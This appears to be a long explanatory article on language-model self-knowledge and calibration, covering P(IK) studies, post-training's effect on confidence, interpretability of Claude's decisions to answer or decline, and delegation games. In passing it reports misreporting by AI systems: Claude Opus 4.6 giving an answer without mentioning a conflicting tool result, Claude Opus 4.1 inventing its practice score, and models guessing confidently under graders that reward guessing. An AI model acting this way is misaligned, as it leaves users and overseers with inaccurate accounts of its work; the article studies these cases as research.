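A predictor could do well on trivia just by recognizing questions that are hard for nearly every model, such as those about obscure people and places. A low P(IK) on such questions needn't reflect anything about the particular model. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this problem with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design and roughly equal ability but different training text. A's training text was a high-quality collection repeated four times, while B's was one copy of that collection mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

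After training each model to predict its own success on TriviaQA, the researchers looked at test questions that only one of them answered correctly.

| Mean P(IK) | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the questions that it alone got right than to those that only the other model got right. The gaps were small, at 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. P(IK) therefore measured more than general difficulty, which would have led both models to give higher scores to the same set of questions. Even on the questions that it alone answered correctly, each model's average was below 50%.

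This result still doesn't require a model to have any special insight into itself. A's predictor had learned from A's record of successes and failures. If A did well on film, say, and badly on sport, any capable model could have learned that pattern from the record.

To separate the effect of the record from that of the model, the researchers trained both models, A and B, on each model's record of successes and failures, which gave four predictors. If a model has private information about what it knows, it should learn to predict its own successes better than the other model can. The starting model made almost no difference in predicting A's successes, with an AUROC of 0.8633 starting from A and 0.8631 starting from B. B's successes were predicted better starting from B (0.8717) than from A (0.8460). Results were similar when the test included only questions on which the two models differed.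 Kadavath and colleagues called the outcome mixed but encouraging.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* also acknowledges a problem with the target, which it credits to the researcher Owain Evans. P(IK) measures the chance of answering correctly, which usually depends on knowledge but doesn't have to. For example, if a model is asked to name a composite integer from 1 to 100 (one that is neither 1 nor a prime) and picks a number at random, it will be right about 75% of the time. Its correct P(IK) is then about 0.75, even though it may not know what "composite" means.

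### Later tests of models predicting one another

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) repeated the swap with newer and larger models. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict, from an MMLU exam question alone, whether a given model would get it right. The two models have the same number of layers and the same width, which makes the comparison cleaner. The table compares their AUROCs with Anthropic's.

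| Pair of models | First predicts itself | Second predicts first | Second predicts itself | First predicts second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (2022) | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B (2025) | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.753 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little private information about their own correctness. Qwen predicted itself better than Llama did, but it also predicted Llama slightly better than Llama predicted itself, so Qwen may just be the better predictor. Averaging the two self-advantages in a pair roughly cancels the effect of one model being a better predictor overall. This leaves an advantage of about 0.013 for both pairs in the table, and 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models they also tested. With about 3,500 test questions, differences that small could be chance.

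A small advantage could also be hard to see because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed in this way on about 80% of factual questions. On those questions, anything that predicts one model's success also predicts another's.

Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, were trained to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. Some read the target's own activations, and others read those of a different model given the same question. Across full test sets, the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage, but they did give one on factual questions where the two models' results differed. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the AUROC advantage on TriviaQA, averaged over layers,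 was between 0.015 and 0.034 and was statistically significant for all four models. The advantage was absent in mathematics.

Even so, the probes predicted poorly on the disputed questions. The published figures imply AUROCs of about 0.49 to 0.57 there for probes on a model's own activations, so the activations contained some private information but not enough to be useful alone.

The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense if the private information comes from memory. Two models can recognize the same hard equation, but the obscure facts each one retains depend on its training. Ashuach and colleagues found that the advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones, which fits this explanation.

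*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses related studies in which models learned to predict their own behaviour better than other models could. Critics had replied that models are good at predicting whatever resembles them, and that a model most resembles itself. Anthropic accepts that models predict themselves better, but attributes this to the concepts each has learned and does not take it as evidence that a model observes its own processing.

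Other work confirms that much of the signal is shared. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes on activations recorded before the answer predicted how hard questions are for humans (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that cues in the question have inflated many reported successes at predicting false answers.

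In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) trained three open models to predict their own accuracy on kinds of visual task, such as counting objects or reading charts, and tested them on kinds left out of training. Before training, the predictions were 13 to 16 points too high on average. Training on a model's own results brought its predictions within about two points of its accuracy, while training on another model's results moved them toward that model's accuracy.

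The models had learned to predict their overall accuracy, but not which kinds of task they would do worse on. They correctly chose which of two new kinds of task they would do better on 48% to 68% of the time, with pairs weighted by the gap in accuracy. Choosing by the average accuracy of other models gave the right answer 94% to 96% of the time.

Kim and Moon found better information about a model's particular strengths and weaknesses once it began to answer. They gave 26 open models five questions of each kind, without grading the answers, and averaged the probabilities the models gave to their own answers. After removing the difficulty shared by all the models, these averages correlated at 0.26 with those strengths and weaknesses, compared with 0.12 for predictions made beforehand. P(IK) is estimated before the model answers, so it may miss some of this information.

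The most favourable result for self-knowledge also concerns attempts a model has already made. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) rated each question's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it, and compared only questions with the same rating. Stated confidence still separated right from wrong attempts with an AUROC of 0.74. Using the model's past record raised this to 0.79, and a different model's record did not provide the same information. Three models give only four difficulty ratings, so questions with the same rating could still differ considerably in difficulty.

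### The same question in released Claude models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the P(IK) training on Claude, but two studies have looked for self-knowledge in Claude's behaviour. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude models from Claude 3 Haiku to Sonnet 4.5, whether they could answer specific questions. For each pair of models, Moran and Whiting checked whether the one that said yes did better than the one that said no.

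Moran and Whiting conclude that Claude's self-assessments describe the performance of Google's Gemini as well as Claude's own. Once they allowed for some models being more accurate overall, the models were hardly better at predicting their own performance than each other's. On factual questions, the models mostly agreed about which were hard and differed in how readily they said yes. But Moran and Whiting recorded a single yes or no per question, which could easily miss an advantage as small as the one Ashuach and colleagues found.

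Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used a game instead of self-reports. To get the most right answers for its team, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate. Ackerman tested whether models kept the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Many did to some extent, but the correlation did not exceed 0.3 in any model, including five Claude models from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. Signs of difficulty often influenced the decision at least as much as whether the model had answered correctly before.

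Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose choices made the team more accurate than its better member would have been alone. The gain was 5.4 points on difficult science questions and 8.6 on short factual ones. Ackerman did not control for how other models did on each question, so some of the remaining correlation could reflect some questions being harder for all models.

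## What post-training does to calibration

Nearly all of Anthropic's 2022 results came from base models, whereas every public version of Claude has been through post-training. Researchers who compared models before and after post-training usually found that calibration got worse. How much worse depends on which kind of confidence they measured, and some of the decline is easy to reverse.

### Why predicting text favours calibration

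*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can become calibrated without reaching the lowest possible penalty for text prediction, where its probabilities would match the true frequencies. No real model reaches that minimum. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions and gets 60% of them right. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, the model's average penalty is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would cut the penalty to 0.673 without the model learning any new facts. Long training should correct errors that are this easy to fix, so a fully trained base model should have few of them left.

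The improvement is easy only if the model can predict its likely answer before it starts writing. For example, its reply to a question about the capital of France might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The capital". To make a Paris answer less likely, the model has to adjust the probabilities of all these openings. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that base models would be calibrated on the meaning of short answers, but not on answers reached through step-by-step reasoning, where the conclusion is hard to predict in advance.

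To test this, they measured confidence by sampling repeated answers to each question and using another language model to group answers with the same meaning. They tested models of 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, asking for a single word, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first, so reasoning can disrupt this kind of calibration without any reinforcement learning. Post-trained models weren't reliably well calibrated in any of the three styles.

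### Where reinforcement learning moves probability

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the training process scores it, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The score doesn't directly reward the model for matching its probabilities to how often each answer is right. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right, answer B has a 40% chance, and a right answer scores one point. A model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time averages 0.52 points, while one that always picks A averages 0.6. The reward therefore favours a model that gives A a probability of 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time.

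The standard form of RLHF limits this by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model. If π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* before training, π(*y*) its probability afterwards, *r*(*y*) its reward and β the penalty weight, then training tries to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities haven't changed and grows as they move apart. The best possible result is

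$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This follows because the quantity to maximize equals β ln *Z* minus β times the divergence of π from π\*. The first part is fixed, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*.

Training thus multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. If the penalty weight β is 0.5 and one of two equally likely answers earns one more point of reward than the other, their probabilities become 88% and 12%. A smaller β produces a larger shift.

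One special case shows when the damage is fully reversible. Suppose an answer's reward is proportional to the logarithm of its old probability, so that *r*(*y*) = *c* ln π<sub>0</sub>(*y*), with *c* positive. The formula then gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{1+c/\beta}$$

This is pure sharpening, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely by the same rule. A temperature of 1 + *c*/β undoes it exactly, because temperature raises each probability to the power 1/*T*. If *c*/β is 1.5, that temperature is 2.5.

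With other rewards, a single temperature can restore calibration in the middle of the confidence range but leave the model underconfident where it was originally most confident. Suppose the base model is calibrated, there are two options, and a right answer earns one point. An option's expected reward is then its original probability rather than the logarithm of that probability. With β at one third, training raises a confidence of 60% to 73% and a confidence of 99% to 99.95%. A temperature of 2.5 returns the 73% to 60%, but it lowers the 99.95% to 95%, which is below the original 99%.

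A reward unrelated to correctness can distort a model's probabilities in a way that rescaling by temperature can't fix. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, but raters prefer the tone of the less likely one, and training on that preference multiplies its odds by 2.7. The split becomes roughly 36% to 64%. Adjusting the temperature never changes which answer is more likely, so it can't restore the original order.

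### Anthropic's test at a temperature of 2.5

Kadavath and colleagues ran one quick experiment on RLHF models, which they had trained from their base models to be helpful and harmless. These models looked very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. Needing the same temperature for all three suggests that training had sharpened the probabilities in much the same way on each.

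If a model assigns two options probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, a temperature of 2.5 raises each to the power 0.4, giving 0.996 and 0.158, which normalize to about 0.86 and 0.14. If the model is right on 86% of such questions, this removes 13 points of overconfidence. The effect is larger with more options because each unlikely option gains probability. If a model assigns 0.97 to one option and 0.01 to each of three others, the same temperature lowers the top probability to about 0.68.

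Kadavath and colleagues weren't surprised by the poor calibration, because reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. They also point to earlier Anthropic tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. Both results fit with sharpening. The paper shows the calibration results only as curves, so "largely" is the researchers' own judgment of how complete the fix was.

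"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. Its experiment covered only one training recipe from 2022 and predates the large-scale use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

Changing the temperature doesn't change the accuracy of a model that always gives its top-rated option. With two options, it doesn't change the AUROC either, because the order of questions from most to least confident stays the same. The repair worked because the probabilities were still informative but on the wrong scale.

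Claude's users can't apply this correction directly, because they can't see its token probabilities. Rescaling the results of repeated sampling is a poor substitute. If Claude gives an answer with a probability of 0.99, twenty independent samples will all give that answer about 82% of the time. The estimated confidence is then 100%, which temperature scaling can't lower.

### Other models before and after RLHF

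OpenAI found a similar loss of calibration in GPT-4. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the model's calibration charts for multiple-choice questions, which show that it was well calibrated after pretraining and worse calibrated after reinforcement learning.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, with and without RLHF on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. RLHF generally worsened the ECE of the model's probabilities and lowered a second score, which measures how accurate the remaining answers are as the least confident ones are removed. That score also depends on the model's overall accuracy, so the drop doesn't prove that the model became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

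The paper shows the before-and-after comparison only as a chart, but it gives detailed figures for the RLHF version, Llama-2-70B-Chat. The researchers estimated the model's internal confidence from how often ten sampled answers agreed, and separately asked it to give an answer with a probability. They then fitted a temperature to each set of confidences.

| ECE of Llama-2-70B-Chat | Sample agreement | Sample agreement, rescaled | Stated confidence | Stated confidence, rescaled |
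|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.124 | 0.071 | 0.067 |
| SciQ | 0.266 | 0.189 | 0.196 | 0.053 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.361 | 0.386 | 0.172 |

Adjusting the temperature improved the calibration of sampled confidence much less than it had improved the calibration of the probabilities in Anthropic's test. One likely reason is that ten matching samples count as 100% confidence at any temperature, whereas Anthropic read exact probabilities for lettered options. Answering questions without options is also a different task, and on TruthfulQA such questions can lead the model to repeat a popular misconception in every sample.

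The stated confidence had a lower ECE than sample agreement on all three tests. Tian and colleagues also found this pattern, less consistently, in Claude 1 and Claude 2. RLHF can therefore damage a model's probabilities and still leave it able to state a more accurate number. But sample agreement did better on the second score for TriviaQA and SciQ, so it may have been the better guide to which answers to keep.

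*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on reworded questions. Rewording did little to improve the base model's calibration, which suggests that it was already well calibrated on each wording. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording. Such a model could give the same answer every time to one wording and a different answer to another, so repeating a single prompt would make it look more certain than it is.

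Some of the loss of calibration may come from the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Base model training has no built-in division between speakers.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Models that reason before answering often learn through a simpler kind of reinforcement learning that gives one point for a right final answer and none for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects stated confidence and whether a different reward could improve it. They trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but two thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them.

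One version of the model learned from the right-or-wrong reward. Another also had to state a confidence *q*, and its reward included a Brier penalty:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a chance *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

$$p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence *q* equal to *p*, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

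The reward needs both the point for a correct answer and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The same problem returns if a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty. An honest answer at 50% confidence would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate error at 0% would earn zero. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier version avoids this because its penalty can never exceed the point for being right.

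They tested the models on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
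| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward worsened ECE on the unfamiliar datasets but improved it on HotpotQA. Confidence appears to have risen in both cases, because the trained model scored almost exactly what a model that always states 100% would score, which is an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.5. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 23 points, which more than offset the higher confidence, but accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets hardly changed, so the higher confidence increased the calibration error there.

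MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026), a university account of the work, quotes Puri as saying that "The models become more capable and more overconfident at the same time." This fits the results as long as it doesn't mean that calibration error rose on every task. Training on mathematics problems gave the same pattern. The right-or-wrong reward lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.39 to 0.26 but raised it on other subjects from 0.45 to 0.49. With the Brier term, ECE was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects.

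The base model's stated confidence was already poor, so these numbers don't show that reinforcement learning damaged a good signal. The training also had no penalty for moving away from the base model, and the effect might be smaller with one.

Damani and colleagues also checked an internal signal in the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, the average probability of the tokens in its final answer. This signal's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36, because the model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning and then wrote it out with near certainty. But the signal's AUROC was 0.72, so these probabilities contained information about errors that the model's stated confidence lacked.

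The improvement came mainly from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Prompting the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model whose reward included the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

The ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. A separate model of the same size, trained only to judge the right-or-wrong model's answers, came fairly close, with ECEs of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, but it required running a second model. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence still bunched at a few high values after training of this kind. An extra stage of training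 before the reinforcement learning reduced the bunching and improved calibration.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks create the same problem as right-or-wrong rewards. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

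Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from OpenAI's own models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answers nearly everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question.

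The main objection is that an incentive to guess isn't an incentive to be overconfident. A right-or-wrong grader gives a correct guess the same point whether the model labels it 5% or 95% likely. The argument explains why a model might answer when it should abstain, but a model could guess at every question and still report its doubts accurately. A summary of a talk by Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, includes the stronger claim that treating "I don't know" as an error destroys calibration, but that doesn't follow from the scoring alone. In the Qwen experiment, stated confidence rose even though the right-or-wrong reward ignored it, which offers some support for the claim, but the experiment used only one small model.

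The argument also assumes that developers train and select models for high benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues say this happens throughout development, from the choice of data to the choice of algorithms. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also accept that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so good behaviour under a stated penalty might not carry over to ordinary use.

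These papers use "calibration" in a second sense, which can make the effect of post-training look worse than it is. In this sense, a base model is calibrated if its probabilities for whole pieces of text match the training text. A base model with no information about someone's birthday might give each date a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but almost any date the model writes will be wrong. Under the papers' simplified assumptions, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

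Teaching the model to reply "I don't know" makes its replies more truthful, but it also makes the model less calibrated in the sense of matching the probabilities of its training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) described post-training as reducing both false statements and calibration. Some loss of this kind of calibration is therefore desirable, but that does not justify overconfidence, such as stating 95% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time.

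### What can be inferred about Claude

Anthropic's curves at a temperature of 2.5 are for research models from 2022, not a released Claude. The review by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it covered too few models to show whether Anthropic has published curves from before and after post-training for another Claude. Outsiders can't produce such curves without access to Claude's base model.

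Evidence from other models suggests that post-training probably sharpened Claude's answer probabilities, so agreement among repeated samples probably overstates Claude's chance of being right. We can't estimate from this evidence how large the effect is. The temperature of 2.5 comes from one old training recipe, and there is no evidence that it would suit a current Claude.

The effect on Claude's stated confidence is harder to predict. In the Qwen experiment, the same base model's stated confidence ended up either near certainty on everything or within three points of its accuracy on HotpotQA, depending on the reward. Anyone who doesn't know how Anthropic rewards expressions of confidence has to measure Claude's stated confidence and compare it with how often its answers are correct.

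## Signals of knowing and not knowing inside released Claude models

Researchers can study Claude's confidence without asking Claude to state it. Anthropic can trace what happens inside the network when Claude answers or declines. Anyone with access to the public interface can give Claude a task where the best choice depends on what it knows.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable substitute for part of the network from 30 million features, units that are inactive on most text and often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they graphed which features raised or lowered the activity of others as the model computed the next word. They then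 checked the graph by changing the activity of those features in Claude itself.

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. Without the chat format, the model is no longer writing as the assistant, and it completes the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, which discourages the assistant from making things up.

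The graph suggests that the model declines by default. Features that are active in almost any chat prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. A second group, the "unknown name" features, adds to this push and also seems to switch on by default whenever a name appears. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but for Batkin they are too weak to prevent the apology.

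When the name is famous, as with Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

### Switching the behaviour

If this account is right, changing the "known answer" and "known entity" features should change whether the model answers. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on the two sports questions and on two requests to name a paper by a particular researcher.

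| Request | Normal reply | Change to the "known" features | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Raised | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Lowered | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Raised | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he didn't write | Lowered | Eventually declines |

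In the Karpathy case, the model gave a false answer without any interference. Claude credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous deep learning paper that other people wrote. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. Once it had started to answer, it gave a plausible guess.

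A signal that registers only whether a person's name is familiar could still score well on a broad test. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about familiar people and 10 of 100 about unfamiliar people. The signal would have an AUROC of about 0.85 over all 200 questions. Among the questions about familiar people, its AUROC would be 0.5, because it would be the same for the 80 right answers and the 20 wrong ones. Users would be least likely to get a warning about those 20 errors.

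Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about calling this self-knowledge. They say the model may just be using the people or things in the question to guess what it is likely to know. Kadavath and colleagues faced a similar problem in 2022, when they tried to separate a model's knowledge of itself from its sense of which questions are hard.

### How far four prompts go

The interventions are good evidence that these features affect whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers. They can't show how often a familiar name leads to a false answer, because the researchers examined only four chat prompts in detail and chose them to illustrate the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases a biased sample of successes.

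Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most of the interesting effects required large changes relative to the features' normal activity, which suggests that the graph captures only part of the mechanism.

These experiments also do not test calibration. The "known" features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so their strength varies by degree, and it might rise with the chance of a correct answer. Testing that would require hundreds of questions with graded answers.

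Lindsey and colleagues also often found features near the end of the network that become active just before a particular word and make that word less likely. One of them lowers the probability of "Austin" when it is the likely next word. The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence in its output, but they aren't sure what the features do or why they are so common.

### Unspoken answers in newer Claude models

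Anthropic's newer methods for reading activations are less directly relevant to confidence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

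The researchers used this on a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result. The user asked it to run code to compute a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later relied on that result. A graph of features supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Claude read the problem, and it had more influence on the final answer than the feature for the tool's 92. The descriptions also mentioned that the answer was incorrect, but only at the point where Claude wrote it, so the researchers think Claude registered the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive.

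Claude's own answer was right, and trusting it over a faulty tool was reasonable, but the reply gave the user no sign that there had been two answers. The case shows that Claude had an internal preference it didn't mention, but not how probable it considered 491 to be. The descriptions can also be wrong. They often contain false details about the text the model has just read. Claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims about the text. A description of Claude as "unsure" would need separate evidence, as the 491 case did.

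In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which activations a model can put into words. Its main method estimates how an activation affects the words a model might produce later, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, whether or not it produces them.

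In one experiment, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the activation pattern for each concept into a part that lines up with these ready words and a remainder. The ready-word part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. But when the researchers replaced that part with the one from another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely replies 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

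If doubt works the same way, Claude could carry information about its likely errors that it can't readily report. A classifier trained on its activations might pick out wrong answers better than its stated confidence does. The experiment used concepts such as sports and countries, so this remains a guess.

### Answer or delegate

A model's choices can show whether it uses such information. In Ackerman's game, a model either answers each question itself or passes it to a teammate, and is never asked to report its confidence.

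Ackerman used 447 difficult science questions from GPQA and 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA. Each set had a multiple-choice version and a short-answer version. In the game, the prompt began with 50 practice questions that showed how often the teammate was right.

The highest correlation between a model's choices and its results on the earlier test was only 0.3, but even a model that used its confidence perfectly might not score much higher. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of the test and a 30% chance in the other, and its confidence matches those chances. If it keeps the first half, the correlation between its choices and its results is only 0.4, because it will still answer some of those questions incorrectly. The AUROC of its confidence is 0.7. In Ackerman's tests, the AUROC of the models' answer probabilities was between 0.5 and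 0.75.

In the game, the same model and a teammate who gets half of any questions right would together score 60%, ten points more than either would alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gains of 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA are therefore substantial, though it made no such gain on the other two versions of the questions. No other Claude model made such a gain on any of the four versions.

Claude Opus 4.1, the newest Claude in the study, did surprisingly poorly, and its explanations suggest a possible reason. When the prompt didn't restrict it to a one-letter reply, it often explained its choices, and it sometimes made up its score on the practice questions, claiming 11 out of 50 in one reply and 32 in another. It passed on a question about a song's length, saying the question was very specific, but chose to answer one about a games company that it also called highly specific. Ackerman takes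 these contradictions as a sign that no real internal signal was guiding the choices.

For Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, Ackerman had only one answer per question from the earlier test, so a lucky guess counted the same as solid knowledge. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman could compare the models' choices with how evenly those probabilities were spread over the options. This more sensitive test found correlations of up to almost 0.5 for the best model.

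The models' choices to delegate also reflected misleading cues. Across all the models, nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at them. Stated confidence was usually a worse signal than these choices. Among models with token probabilities, it tracked visible signs of difficulty more closely than the choices did, and answer probabilities less closely.

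A second game tested whether a model can predict its own answer, which is different from judging whether that answer is right. Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could work out its earlier answer would avoid it. Models also change answers without good reason, so Ackerman compared the result with a version in which the model was told its first answer had been lost. On both sets of multiple-choice questions, Claude 3 Haiku changed its answers no more often when told they were wrong than when told they were lost. Many newer models did change more often when told they were wrong, but even the best changed only about half as often as they should have.

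### Confidence and the threshold for acting

A model can have a good sense of what it knows and still make poor choices if it is too willing or too reluctant to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) separated this sense of what a model knows from its willingness to answer in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, and models from DeepSeek and Qwen. They didn't test Claude, but their design shows what a fuller test of Claude would look like.

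They first gave each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded its confidence in the option it chose. They then asked the same questions again with an extra option to abstain, and fitted this equation to the choices:

$$P(\text{abstain})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_C C+\beta_D D)}}$$

*C* is the model's confidence from the first round, and *D* is the question's difficulty, which they measured by how often GPT-4o got it right in 20 runs with the options shuffled. The β values are fitted numbers. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence is

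$$C^*=-\frac{\beta_0+\beta_D D}{\beta_C}$$

If β<sub>C</sub> is −8 and the other terms add up to 4, this threshold is 0.5. The model then abstains 17% of the time at 70% confidence and 83% of the time at 30%. If the other terms add up to 6, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the model abstains 60% of the time at 70% confidence. It would seem much less confident, although its confidence hadn't changed.

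Ackerman's correlations don't separate a poor signal from a badly placed threshold, so either could explain a weak result for Claude. Thresholds also seem hard to guess. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested when models make a decision themselves and when they pass it on, and found that the thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points. The thresholds of two Qwen models of very different sizes differed by 25 points.

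Kumaran and colleagues found that all four models they analysed abstained more often when confidence was lower, even after accounting for difficulty. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the other explanations they tested, such as the type of question.

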